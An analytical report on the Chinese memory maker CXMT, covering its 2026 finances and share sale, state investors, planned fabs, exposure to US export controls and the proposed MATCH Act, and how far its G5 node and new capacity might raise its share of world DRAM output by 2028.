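CXMT's gross profit rose by about 20 billion yuan between the second and third quarters, but profit attributable to shareholders rose by only about 1 billion, less than the margins suggest. Taxes, research spending or the share of profit due to other investors in the fabs may account for the difference, but the headline figures don't separate them.

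CXMT's managers also underestimated the boom. In December 2025 they expected a loss of 0.6 to 1.6 billion yuan for the year, but the company made a profit of 1.87 billion. In May 2026 they forecast first-half revenue of 110 to 120 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC*. Actual revenue was at least 25% higher, even though more than four months of the period had passed when they made the forecast. Companies often forecast cautiously before a share sale, but an error this large is a reason to distrust any estimate of CXMT's 2028 profits.

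### The July 2026 share sale

CXMT set out to raise 29.5 billion yuan, about $4.3 billion, and raised 57.9 billion by selling 6.69 billion new shares at 8.66 yuan each. Those shares make up a tenth of the enlarged company. The banks running the sale could also sell up to 15% more shares. 곽 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 매출 600%대 급증 전망…최대 4000억 자사주 매입*, puts the proceeds at up to 66.61 billion yuan, which matches the total if the banks sell all the extra shares.

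Accounts differ on what the money is for. Counterpoint Research listed CXMT's next process node, HBM3 and new manufacturing capacity as uses. The draft prospectus names three projects, none of which is a new fab. Two upgrade existing production lines and DRAM technology, and Wang and colleagues put their combined budget at 20.5 billion yuan. The third is long-term research, with a budget of 9 billion yuan. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the project plans.

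Money spent on upgrading production lines would not show up in a forecast of wafers per month. But the three projects account for only 29.5 billion yuan, and the IPO raised about 28 billion yuan more than that, which CXMT could spend on new capacity. In *长鑫科技重启 IPO*, a Bank of China International research note, 苏 (2026) expected the listing to start a new round of expansion because the existing fabs were full.

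### How many fabs the money would buy

CXMT says in its draft prospectus that a new DRAM fab costs more than $10 billion. Its balance sheet supports this figure. By mid-2025 the company had spent 218.5 billion yuan (about $32 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate) on the buildings and equipment then in use, or roughly $11 billion for each of its three fabs.

Wang and colleagues put CXMT's capacity at 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. On that figure, CXMT had spent at least $120 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, compared with the $100 million Nomura assumes. Some of the money went on offices and research facilities, but Nomura's estimate still looks low, if anything.

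At $10 billion a fab, the $8.55 billion from the share sale would not quite pay for one. CXMT forecasts a profit of 131 to 132.5 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026 (Li, 2026, *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit*). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's profit will be about 186 billion yuan, or $28 billion, enough for between two and three fabs. Together, the share sale and a year's profit would pay for about three and a half fabs at most.

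Profit is only a rough measure of the cash available. CXMT's operations generated 131.2 billion yuan of cash in the first half of 2026, before spending on new plant, which is nearly enough to pay for two fabs. But CXMT also has to keep its existing lines up to date, and it had liabilities of 196.6 billion yuan at the end of March, according to *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026).

Guo Tao, the AI specialist quoted by CCPIT, concludes that CXMT can now fund itself and is much better placed to survive a downturn. CXMT can fund itself at today's prices, but its resilience in a downturn is less certain. In its listing notice, CXMT warns that large price rises cannot continue, and that weaker AI demand combined with new capacity across the industry could push it back into loss. The market price of DRAM ranged from $1.78 to $7.89 per gigabyte between 2015 and 2025, so a fab that CXMT commits to when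 prices peak could open when they are near their low.

### Hefei's patient money

Hefei's investment companies paid for most of CXMT's first phase, following an approach known as the "Hefei model". The city buys a large stake in one important manufacturer, then attracts suppliers to the area. It had already done this with the display maker BOE, and it also backed the electric-car maker NIO. Two chip packaging and testing companies set up next to CXMT's fab, and one gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT. Wang and colleagues stress that the city, unlike a private fund, had no deadline for getting its money back. The city never sold its stake, which shrank as other investors joined.

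The state is still the dominant investor. CXMT's half-year summary lists three large shareholders as state-owned: a Hefei investment company, the second phase of China's national chip fund, and Anhui province's investment group. Together they held 28.35% before the share sale. The Hefei company also owns 48.9% of the partnership that is CXMT's largest shareholder. Including its portion of that stake, the three held about 39% before the sale and about 35% after it. CXMT still says it has no controlling shareholder, because no single investor can choose a majority of the board. Wang and colleagues suspect the structure is meant to make the company seem less close to the state in the eyes of foreign governments and investors.

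Local governments have also invested directly in the fabs. CXMT owns only 30.68% of the company behind its second Hefei fab and 31.72% of the one behind its Beijing fab. The other owners include Hefei's industrial investment group and investment companies from Yizhuang, the Beijing district where the fab is located. Voting agreements give CXMT control of both companies, so its accounts include all their revenue, but much of their profit belongs to the other owners. In 2025 only 26% of the group's net profit went to CXMT's shareholders. That share had risen to 75% by the first quarter of 2026, so the group figure no longer overstates shareholders' profit about four times, as Wang and colleagues warned.

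This arrangement lets CXMT build more fabs than dividing $8.55 billion by $10 billion suggests. If partners again pay more than two-thirds of the cost, $8.55 billion would cover CXMT's share of two or three fabs. CXMT was seeking funding for its second Beijing fab in August, when it was already making record profits, which suggests that it still wants to share the cost.

### Does a DRAM maker need 15% of the market?

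Counterpoint Research argues that CXMT is still too small to be safe. It puts the minimum market share for long-term survival at 15%, although the same text also says "around one-sixth", which is nearly 17%. Its research director, MS Hwang, bases the argument on Taiwan's DRAM makers, which he says slipped below 15% in 2008, could not pay for their next fabs and eventually fell to about 3%, mostly in niche products.

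The reasoning behind the threshold is sound. Standard DRAM chips from different makers are nearly interchangeable, so a small maker has to sell at about the same price as a large one, but it spreads the cost of developing each process node over fewer chips. CXMT spent 26% of its 2024 revenue on research and development. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT spends over 30% more than the Big Three to make a bit of DDR5. When prices fall, the maker with the highest costs starts losing money first. It then delays its next fab or node, and its cost disadvantage grows.

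The 15% figure has much weaker support than the reasoning behind it. It comes from one episode, and Hwang gives the combined share of several Taiwanese companies, not the share of a single company like CXMT. CXMT grew from less than 1% of the market in 2023 to about 5% in the third quarter of 2025 while losing money, because Hefei and other state investors kept funding it. Counterpoint's threshold therefore seems to be the market share at which a DRAM maker can survive without state funding.

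Market share is also a poor guide to how much a company can invest when the market is growing this fast. Counterpoint puts DRAM sales in the third quarter of 2026 at about $200 billion, up 369% in a year, according to 박. A company with 15% of the market a year earlier would have had quarterly sales of about $6.4 billion. CXMT, with 9% in the third quarter of 2026, had nearly three times as much. It can pay for its next fabs now, but the threshold will matter again if prices collapse before those fabs are finished.

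Counterpoint does not expect CXMT to reach safety soon. Its main forecast is that CXMT will have 11% of DRAM bits and 9% of revenue in 2028, and it treats 15% of revenue as a milestone to watch for by 2035. If CXMT's managers and state shareholders accept the argument, they have a reason to keep adding capacity even when prices fall. That would be good for memory buyers but would mean more years of losses for CXMT's investors.

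### What the auditors have checked

Deloitte audited CXMT's accounts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 and concluded that they give a fair picture in all material respects. The figures for the losses, the first annual profit and the value of the fabs are therefore well supported. CXMT marks its half-year results for 2026 as unaudited, so most of the boom has yet to go through a full audit. The capacity utilization rates are CXMT's own figures and come from the business chapter of the prospectus, outside the financial statements, though the company is legally responsible for their accuracy.

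None of this shows how much memory CXMT will make in 2028. Wang and colleagues know the filings well, but their forecast of 500,000 wafers a month at the end of that year comes from tracking construction sites. CXMT gives investors mostly short-term guidance. In August, for example, it told them that it expected the DRAM shortage to last through the second half of 2026 and that further trade restrictions could disrupt its supply chain and production, Reuters reported.

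The most useful audited figure for tracking the expansion is construction in progress, the money a company has spent on plant not yet in use. At CXMT it fell from 51.5 billion yuan at the end of 2023 to 32.3 billion in mid-2025, as the company brought new lines into use. For capacity to grow as the forecasters expect in 2027 and 2028, CXMT must have begun spending heavily on new plant since then. Its annual report for 2026, due in spring 2027, should show whether it has.

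## Fabs under construction and access to equipment

CXMT can pay for more fabs while memory prices stay high, but it also needs buildings and equipment. It runs three fabs, and Reuters reports that it is building two more, near Shanghai and Hefei, and is discussing a sixth in Beijing. Most public information about these projects comes from unnamed sources. The biggest threat to the projects is a proposed US law on chipmaking equipment, which Congress may not settle until 2027.

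### Shanghai

Nikkei Asia's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*, published before CXMT's July share sale, gives the most detailed account of the Shanghai site. Its unnamed sources expected the Shanghai plants to have two or three times the capacity of CXMT's base in Hefei. CXMT planned to start installing equipment around the second half of 2026 and begin production in 2027. The plants would make DRAM for servers, computers and cars, and CXMT was also expanding its HBM lines there. Tom's Hardware reports the same capacity and nearly the same dates, probably because it relied on Nikkei's report, so the two are best counted as one source.

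Nikkei's sources expect Shanghai to have two to three times the capacity of Hefei, which is hard to reconcile with other estimates. If CXMT's two Hefei fabs together process about 200,000 wafers a month, Shanghai would process 400,000 to 600,000. Nomura expects only 200,000 from Shanghai, in two phases of 100,000. Reuters' total for all six fabs is a little over 600,000, which leaves about 300,000 for all the new sites combined. Nikkei's sources may have been comparing Shanghai with a single Hefei fab, or describing the capacity the site could reach long after 2028.

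According to 404kresearch, Nomura estimates that the Shanghai site will be able to package about 50,000 HBM wafers a month. CXMT has not confirmed the figure.

### Hefei and Beijing

CXMT broke ground on its first Hefei fab in 2017, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Memory-Chip Challenger Faces A Test* (2026). Reuters reports that a new Hefei fab is under construction, but TrendForce's and Tom's Hardware's accounts of the story give no capacity or opening date for it. If Shanghai adds 200,000 wafers a month, Reuters' total of 600,000 leaves only about 100,000 for the new Hefei fab and the second Beijing fab together. Either both fabs are small or the total will end up well above 600,000.

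The second Beijing fab, which would be next to the existing one in the Yizhuang district, is still a proposal. *CXMT reportedly weighs second Beijing DRAM fab as Chinese cities compete* (Chen, 2026) described early financing talks in August with entities backed by the city government. TrendForce reports that the talks began before CXMT's share sale, so they do not show that the company still needed outside money afterwards.

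TrendForce and Tom's Hardware report that CXMT is seeking at least 60 million yuan ($8.9 million) from the body that governs the Yizhuang development zone. That is less than a thousandth of the cost of a $10 billion fab. At Nomura's estimate of $100 million per 1,000 wafers a month, it would pay for about 90 wafers of monthly capacity.

The figure is probably a mistake for 60 billion yuan, or $8.9 billion. Outside investors own about 68% of the company behind CXMT's existing Beijing fab, and the same share of a $13 billion fab would be about $8.8 billion. Both articles rely on the same Reuters story, so their agreement does not confirm the number. Because other explanations are possible, the size of the funding request is best treated as unknown.

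| Site | Status | Wafers per month | Dates | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hefei, two fabs | Running | About 200,000 in total, unofficial | First fab begun in 2017 | Reuters, ChinaTechNews |
| Beijing, first fab | Running | About 100,000, unofficial | Not given | Reuters |
| Shanghai | Under construction | 200,000 (Nomura); two or three times Hefei (Nikkei) | Equipment from about the second half of 2026, production in 2027 | Nikkei Asia, Nomura |
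| Hefei, new fab | Under construction | Not given | Not given | Reuters |
| Beijing, second fab | Early funding talks in August 2026 | Not given | Not given | Reuters |

### From an empty building to saleable chips

A fab begins as a shell around a cleanroom, a sealed hall with filtered air and a floor that keeps out vibration. Building the shell and cleanroom commonly takes a year or two. Engineers then bring in the machines, connect them to power, gas and purified water, and calibrate them. Nikkei's dates for Shanghai suggest that production starts roughly six months to a year after the first machines go in.

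The early wafers are mostly for testing. A wafer typically spends two to three months in a DRAM fab, so engineers who change an early step may wait that long to see the effect on finished chips. They raise the yield through many such trials while more machines arrive. In Nomura's forecast, each 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity takes about a year to bring into use.

Customers then test the chips for compatibility and reliability before ordering in volume. Many large PC makers finished approving CXMT's DRAM around mid-2026, according to a Nikkei report that TrendForce summarises. That was about a year and a half after CXMT began mass-producing DDR5. Approving a familiar chip from a new fab should be quicker but still adds time.

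On this timetable, a Shanghai line that received its first machines in late 2026 would probably produce few chips for sale before the second half of 2027. Machines that arrive in late 2027 would add little to memory supply before late 2028. CXMT also has to staff the new sites, and Tom's Hardware estimates that going from three fabs to six would take thousands of experienced engineers.

### What the official record confirms

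CXMT has confirmed much less in its own documents than news outlets have reported. According to 404kresearch, CXMT expects to complete the upgrade and research projects in its prospectus in stages through 2028, but completing them would not prove that any new fab had opened.

In September 2026 CXMT announced another 35 billion yuan of investment, this time in wafer testing and product development. Much of the money will come from the surplus raised in the share sale, according to Yicai Global's *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities*. The added testing capacity suggests that CXMT expects to make more wafers. But the surplus was only about 28 billion yuan, so this plan leaves little of it for new fabs, and profits, loans and local partners will have to pay for most of them.

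Building permits, environmental approvals and equipment tenders would be better evidence, because they can show a site's planned capacity or which machines a company is buying. Neither Nikkei's article nor the accounts of Reuters' story cite any. CXMT did not respond to Nikkei's questions, and one of the people Nikkei quotes works for a supplier that benefits when CXMT expands.

Nikkei, Reuters and Counterpoint all report the Shanghai project, so its existence is not in much doubt, but its size and opening dates are far less certain. No opening date, even a rough one, is available for the new Hefei fab.

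### Which export rules apply to CXMT

US export controls aim to stop Chinese companies from getting the equipment needed to make DRAM with 18-nanometre-class or finer process technology, Tom's Hardware reports. The restrictions depend on what a fab makes, so an exporter may be allowed to sell a machine to a plant making older chips but not to one making advanced DRAM.

CXMT already appears to be past the limit. Nomura puts its main production at 16–17 nanometres and expects it to move to 14–15. CXMT's filings describe only five generations of its own technology and do not give sizes in nanometres, according to 404kresearch, so outsiders cannot use them to check Nomura's figures.

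The US rules also stop American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs. Japan announced its own export controls in 2023 (TrendForce, *China's Matured Node Expansion Overcasted as Japan Announced Export Control Regulations*, 2023), and the Netherlands requires export licences for ASML's immersion scanners. But both countries still let their companies service machines already in Chinese fabs, including models they can no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. CXMT can therefore still have its machines serviced by ASML and by Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition machines.

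CXMT is not on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, but Washington designated it in June 2026 as a company with ties to the Chinese military. Semafor reported in August that CXMT had told investors the designation would have no material adverse effect. The US Commerce Department issued a new rule on 16 November, but it concerns remote access to AI chips, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026).

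Analysts have overestimated the effect of export controls on CXMT before. In early 2025, TrendForce's *CXMT's Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* predicted that the controls would hinder CXMT's DDR5 and LPDDR5X business in the long term. The company now sells both in large volumes. Omdia may have made the same mistake when it forecast no growth in 2026.

US restrictions have affected two other Chinese memory makers very differently. US action derailed Fujian Jinhua's (JHICC's) rise just as CXMT was starting out. YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, has been on the Entity List since 2022 and is still expanding. Three people told Nikkei Asia that it had largely overcome the controls by making chips with less advanced machines.

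CXMT is in a stronger position than Jinhua was, because it already has three working fabs and large profits. But YMTC's experience may not fully apply to CXMT, since flash memory and DRAM need different mixes of machines.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The proposed Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would close the gap between American and allied rules and restrict CXMT. Republican and Democratic senators introduced it in April 2026, and the House has a similar bill.

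The first is a ban on selling certain essential machines to any buyer in China, except existing foreign-owned fabs. The original House bill named immersion scanners and cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. An amendment removed the etchers, leaving only immersion scanners under the countrywide ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

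The second is a much broader ban aimed at five Chinese companies, including CXMT. According to the office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's main Senate sponsor, it would cut off all foreign exports, servicing and technical support to their fabs. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office, says the House version also covers subsidiaries and affiliates. Under that version, CXMT could not avoid the ban by putting a fab in a company it controls but only partly owns, as it has done in Beijing and Hefei.

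The timetable appears in the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the text as introduced:

- Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments must list the machines and fabs it covers. They must also start talks with allies immediately.
- Within 150 days, the Commerce Department must restrict American-made equipment. By the same deadline, the two departments must certify whether each allied supplier country has adopted equivalent rules.
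- If a country has not, and diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must apply US controls to that country's exports and servicing.
- The departments can extend the deadline for certifying allies once, by up to 90 days.

Under the Senate text, the US would claim authority over any foreign machine that contains American content or chips made with American technology. That would cover ASML's scanners and Tokyo Electron's machines.

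### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the MATCH Act, and its supporters are now trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In early December, *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reported that the MATCH Act had become more likely to pass before the end of the year.

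A few days later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the proposal was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). On 8 December the Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to lobby against the proposal. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology, so a delay would not necessarily end the bill's chances.

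The Netherlands has a lot to lose from the controls. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's net sales, and that JPMorgan estimates the controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. An earlier article, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026), reported that up to $9 billion of sales was at risk. The Dutch prime minister has called the bill "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner has also objected to the US imposing controls on its allies.

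Even if Congress acts quickly, the allied restrictions would not take effect for months. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026 with the Senate's deadlines, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027. A full extension would move the deadline for allies to 28 August. CXMT could install many of the machines for Shanghai's first phase before then, but most of those for the second phase would probably arrive too late. On Nomura's figures, CXMT would then have capacity for about 450,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, the same as if each phase opened a year late.

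고 expects the bill to make it harder for Samsung and SK Hynix to expand and upgrade their Chinese plants, depending on the exemptions. 고 also expects it to help the two companies keep their market power by slowing CXMT. Neither effect would help memory buyers.

### Stockpiled machines and servicing

CXMT has a reason to buy foreign machines before the rules tighten. The Senate bill treats stockpiling as a serious risk, and if the departments extend the deadline, they must report what they have done to prevent it. The bill contains no estimate of how many machines CXMT or any other company has stockpiled.

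In mid-2025, CXMT had 32.3 billion yuan of plant not yet in use, according to its accounts. That puts a rough upper limit on its uninstalled machinery of about $4.8 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate. At Nomura's cost estimate, that would pay for capacity of about 48,000 wafers a month, roughly a quarter of what Nomura expects from Shanghai. CXMT has earned far more since then and could have bought many more machines, but other memory makers also want ASML's scanners, according to Tom's Hardware.

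Stockpiled machines also lose value if no one can maintain them. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the most advanced machines could stop working within a year without that support, though it is more sceptical in its own analysis. Most of these engineers are Chinese and were hired locally, so CXMT or a Chinese contractor could employ them if the foreign companies had to leave.

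Spare parts would be harder to replace than people. For example, a scanner needs new lasers from time to time, which usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. It is unclear whether the bill would stop these companies from supplying CXMT. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might provide a substitute. CXMT therefore seems more likely to lose output gradually than to shut down suddenly, but its scanners would be the most vulnerable equipment.

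### How far Chinese machines can replace foreign ones

Nomura estimates that about 40% of CXMT's equipment is Chinese. YMTC's third fab in Wuhan will get more than half of its equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to AllMind's *Exclusive-Chinese chipmaker YMTC plans new factories amid heightened US-Sino trade tensions*, a summary of a Reuters report. The fab is due to reach 50,000 wafers a month by 2027, and Nikkei Asia reports that half of its capacity will go to DRAM. If both reports are right, YMTC could add about 25,000 DRAM wafers a month using mostly Chinese equipment.

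These percentages do not show how much a fab could make without imports. Every wafer has to pass through every step, so a line with Chinese machines for nine steps out of ten would still stop if it had no machine for the tenth.

Chinese equipment makers are strongest in etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk considers their technology at or near the level needed for advanced chips. But their machines may process fewer wafers an hour, and they would struggle to replace whole fleets of foreign equipment quickly. *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion as AI and memory boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that the leading suppliers are raising money and buying other companies to expand. *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* (Li, 2026) reports that CXMT is also speeding up its tests of Chinese machines.

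Chinese toolmakers are much further behind in lithography, and none yet makes immersion scanners in volume. The amended House bill would therefore still hurt CXMT, even though the bill's countrywide ban covers only that one type of machine.

Materials are another weakness. CXMT still buys most of its advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, from Japan. 404kresearch argues that raising the Chinese share of its equipment from 40% to 60% would achieve little if yields fell sharply as a result. According to Nomura, CXMT considers yield and profit when choosing machines, so it may keep buying foreign ones for as long as it can.

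### Nomura's sanctions scenario

Nomura names the MATCH Act and the Entity List among the main risks to its forecast. Its test of a delay in Shanghai, which removes 200,000 wafers a month from the 2028 forecast, helps gauge these risks. The delay would cut that year's revenue by 30% and shareholders' profit by 33%. Applied to Nomura's main forecast, those percentages would lower revenue from about 773 billion yuan to 541 billion and profit from 393 billion to 263 billion.

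404kresearch points out that the test leaves out lost servicing, photoresist shortages and lower yields at the existing fabs, and keeps most of Nomura's assumptions about finer nodes and rising prices. Customers might also move their orders elsewhere, and CXMT could be left with expensive buildings it cannot equip.

The existing fabs matter more to memory buyers than CXMT's profit does. Nomura expects CXMT's effective output to be about 400,000 wafers a month in 2028, and a 30% cut would reduce that to about 280,000. If problems with parts and servicing then reduced output by another fifth, a figure assumed here for illustration, CXMT would make about 224,000 good wafers a month, fewer than the roughly 250,000 Nomura expects for 2026.

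## How much memory the extra wafers would yield

Even if CXMT gets the machines it needs and nearly doubles its wafer capacity, its share of the world's memory will probably rise by only a few percentage points. Its wafers carry far fewer bits than the Big Three's, and the Big Three are expanding too. Part of CXMT's new capacity will also go to HBM, which yields much less memory per wafer.

### The formula

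The amount of usable memory a maker produces in a month is:

**good bits = wafers × chips per wafer × yield × bits per chip**

CXMT's fourth-generation DDR5 chip covers 67 square millimetres and holds 16 gigabits, or two gigabytes. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 970 of them, allowing for incomplete chips around the edge. At an 80% yield, the middle of Nomura's range for CXMT, about 780 would work. Together they would hold roughly 1,560 gigabytes, enough for 97 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

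The forecasts of CXMT's capacity cover only the first term in the formula.

### How CXMT's chips compare with the Big Three's

The best independent evidence on chip density comes from teardowns, in which engineers open a chip and measure its parts under a microscope. *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025) includes measurements by the teardown firm TechInsights of chips made on CXMT's fourth-generation node, G4, and the Big Three's 1b node. All four chips in the table hold 16 gigabits, and the last column is calculated from the chip sizes.

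| Maker and node | Chip size, mm² | Cell size, µm² | Spacing of active areas, nm | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT G4 | 66.99 | 0.0020 | 29.8 | about 970 |
| SK Hynix 1b | 37.98 | 0.00125 | 23.4 | about 1,750 |
| Micron 1b | 36.78 | 0.00133 | 24.0 | about 1,810 |
| Samsung 1b | 36.68 | 0.00123 | 23.5 | about 1,820 |

The Big Three therefore get 80–87% more chips from a 1b wafer than CXMT gets from a G4 wafer. The fairest comparison is with SK Hynix, because its chip is also DDR5, while Samsung's and Micron's are low-power versions. CXMT trails the industry average by much less, with a fifth to a third fewer bits per wafer based on the earlier figures. That average includes older-node and HBM wafers, which carry fewer bits.

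Estimates of CXMT's lag depend on what the analyst measures. The TechInsights text on SemiWiki puts it at three years, because the Big Three began mass-producing 16-gigabit DDR5 in 2021. Nomura estimates that CXMT's main process technology is about five years behind, according to 404kresearch.

Yields are harder to estimate, because a teardown can't show how many chips the maker threw away. CXMT's low profit margins in 2024 and 2025 lead Wang and colleagues to suspect that G4's yield is still below the 85–90% normal for a mature process of its class. In August, TrendForce's *CXMT DDR5 Reportedly Tops 9,000 MT/s on AMD Platform* (2026) repeated a higher figure, a 90% yield for CXMT's DDR5, from the website Wccftech, which had it from the Chinese site MyDrivers.

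Both could be right, since yields usually improve over time and the margins date from earlier years. But a third-hand number with no named source is weak evidence, so Nomura's range of 75–85% is safer to use. If yields rose from 80% to 90%, CXMT would get 12.5% more memory from the same wafers.

### What the G5 node could add

CXMT announced in September 2026 that its next node, G5, had entered mass production. Zhang and Tao (2026), in *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*, report that the company says a G5 wafer carries at least 50% more chips than a G4 wafer. That would be a bigger step than the one from G3 to G4, when density rose by about a third in Choe's measurements.

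The Big Three print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but export controls keep CXMT from getting EUV machines, so it uses quadruple patterning instead. A scanner prints a set of widely spaced lines, then the fab coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two lines for each one printed. Repeating the coating and removal makes four. The method works with older scanners but adds many deposition and etching steps, each of which takes machine time and can introduce faults. Wang and colleagues note that Micron also reached its 1a node without EUV.

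The published dimensions make CXMT's claim plausible. CXMT gives a half-pitch of 11.95 nanometres for G5's active areas, the strips of silicon that hold the transistors, so their full spacing is 23.9 nanometres. This is within the range for the Big Three's 1b chips, although Wang and colleagues classed G5 as equivalent to the older 1a. In all four chips in the table, the cell's area is 2.2 to 2.3 times the square of the chip's active-area spacing. If G5 follows this pattern, its cell would be about 0.0013 square micrometres, roughly 35% smaller than G4's.

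Smaller cells alone would not produce 50% more chips, because cells fill only about half of a G4 chip. The circuits that read, write and control the cells take up the rest, and would also have to shrink by about 30%. They have room to shrink, because they occupy about 33 square millimetres on CXMT's G4 chip and only 16 or 17 on SK Hynix's. CXMT also says that G5 uses high-k metal gates, a transistor design that leaks less current at small sizes.

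*CXMT closes in on DRAM leaders with G5 process breakthrough* (Li, 2026) reports that CXMT considers G5 comparable with the most advanced nodes in mass production. G5 probably still fits fewer chips on each wafer, though. A 50% increase from 970 chips per wafer gives about 1,460, and SK Hynix's 1b would still fit 20% more. The Big Three are also moving to 1c.

The 50% figure counts chips before testing, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production*, and CXMT published no figures for yield, cost or production volume. The 50% figure is also based on an 8-gigabit chip. CXMT's first G5 products hold 24 gigabits, 50% more than their predecessors, but larger chips take up more of the wafer. Multiplying the two 50% gains would count much of the same improvement twice.

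Early yield losses could cancel much of the benefit. In 404kresearch's example, a node fits 30% more bits on a wafer, but the yield falls from 85% to 70%, leaving a gain of only 7%. With 50% more chips per wafer, the same fall in yield would leave a gain of about 24%. G5 would produce fewer working chips per wafer than a G4 line with an 85% yield only if its own yield were below 57%.

If CXMT moved half of 320,000 wafers a month from G4 to G5 and kept the yield steady, its output would rise by a quarter. The increase would match the output of 80,000 extra G4 wafers a month and would need no new fab. But G5's added steps need more machines in the same cleanroom, so a converted line may process fewer wafers than before. Wang and colleagues expected most of CXMT's 2026 output to stay on G4, so the main benefit would come in 2027 and 2028.

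### Why double the wafers is not double the share

CXMT's share of the world's memory depends on how fast it grows compared with everyone else:

**new share = old share × (CXMT's bit growth ÷ the industry's bit growth)**

Counterpoint Research expects CXMT's share of DRAM bits to rise from about 9% in mid-2026 to about 11% in 2028. If CXMT's bits grow to 1.9 times their mid-2026 level, in line with a near-doubling of capacity, the industry's total must grow to about 1.55 times its level (1.9 × 9 ÷ 11), or roughly 25% a year for two years.

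The calculation assumes that CXMT's bits per wafer and the share of its wafers going to HBM are the same in 2028 as in 2026, and that CXMT uses all of its capacity in both years.

An industry growth rate of 25% is reasonable, but estimates vary widely. According to 404kresearch, Nomura's charts show world DRAM output growing by 19% in 2027 and 20% in 2028, while its text puts supply growth at 30–40% a year. CXMT's share would reach 12% at the slower rates but slip to just under 9% at 40% a year, even though its output had nearly doubled.

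Wang and colleagues' forecast suggests that CXMT's growth could slow relative to the Big Three's. They expect CXMT to add 85,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026, compared with 105,000 for the Big Three combined. In 2028, they expect CXMT to add 80,000 and the Big Three 315,000. CXMT's share of wafer capacity, which they expect to reach about 17% in 2027, would therefore stay at about that level through 2028. Its share of bits would be only 12% in 2027, so they do not expect CXMT to close much of the gap in bits per wafer by that year.

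Nomura is much more optimistic and forecasts that CXMT's share of the industry's DRAM bits will reach about 18% by the end of 2028. It expects CXMT's wafer output to grow by 20–25% a year and finer nodes to lift bit growth to 40–45% a year. That would multiply CXMT's bit output by 2.7 to 3.0 from 2025 to 2028. Nomura's charts show the industry's bit output multiplying by 1.84 over the same period, so a 10% share would become 15–17%.

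The yearly growth rates in the charts, 47%, 50% and 40%, would give CXMT a share of nearly 17% in 2028. If CXMT started from 8%, a figure that also appears in Nomura's report, it would reach only 13%. Nomura's growth rates therefore do not produce an 18% share for 2028 as a whole. Only with the higher starting share could they produce 18% for the last weeks of the year, when CXMT's share would be above its annual average.

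Nomura's forecast would also be hard to meet if CXMT had trouble with G5. Between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, nominal capacity would grow 1.96-fold and bit output about 3.1-fold, so each wafer would have to carry 57% more memory. Moving every G4 wafer to G5 at an unchanged yield would raise memory per wafer by only 50%.

The table compares these cases with two others based on the capacity range that the published evidence best supports, 490,000 to 550,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028. Capacity would average about 455,000 to 500,000 wafers a month during that year, compared with 320,000 in 2026.

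| Case | Starting share | CXMT's bits | Industry's bits | Share in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint's forecast, with CXMT nearly doubling | 9% | × 1.9 | × 1.55 | 11% |
| Same, with Nomura's slower industry growth | 9% | × 1.9 | × 1.43 | 12% |
| Same, with industry growth of 40% a year | 9% | × 1.9 | × 1.96 | 9% |
| Nomura's yearly rates from 2025 | 10% | × 3.09 | × 1.84 | 17% |
| Nomura's yearly rates, lower start | 8% | × 3.09 | × 1.84 | 13% |
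| Best-supported capacity, half on G5 | 9% | × 1.8–2.0 | × 1.43 | 11–12% |
| Best-supported capacity, all on G5 | 9% | × 2.1–2.3 | × 1.43 | 13–15% |

Without any G5 wafers, CXMT would make 9–10% of the world's DRAM bits at the best-supported capacity estimate, hardly more than it does now. Its progress with G5, the finer node, therefore matters about as much as its new fabs. A share of 11–12% seems most likely, because converting every line to G5 by 2028 would be fast for a company that is also opening new sites.

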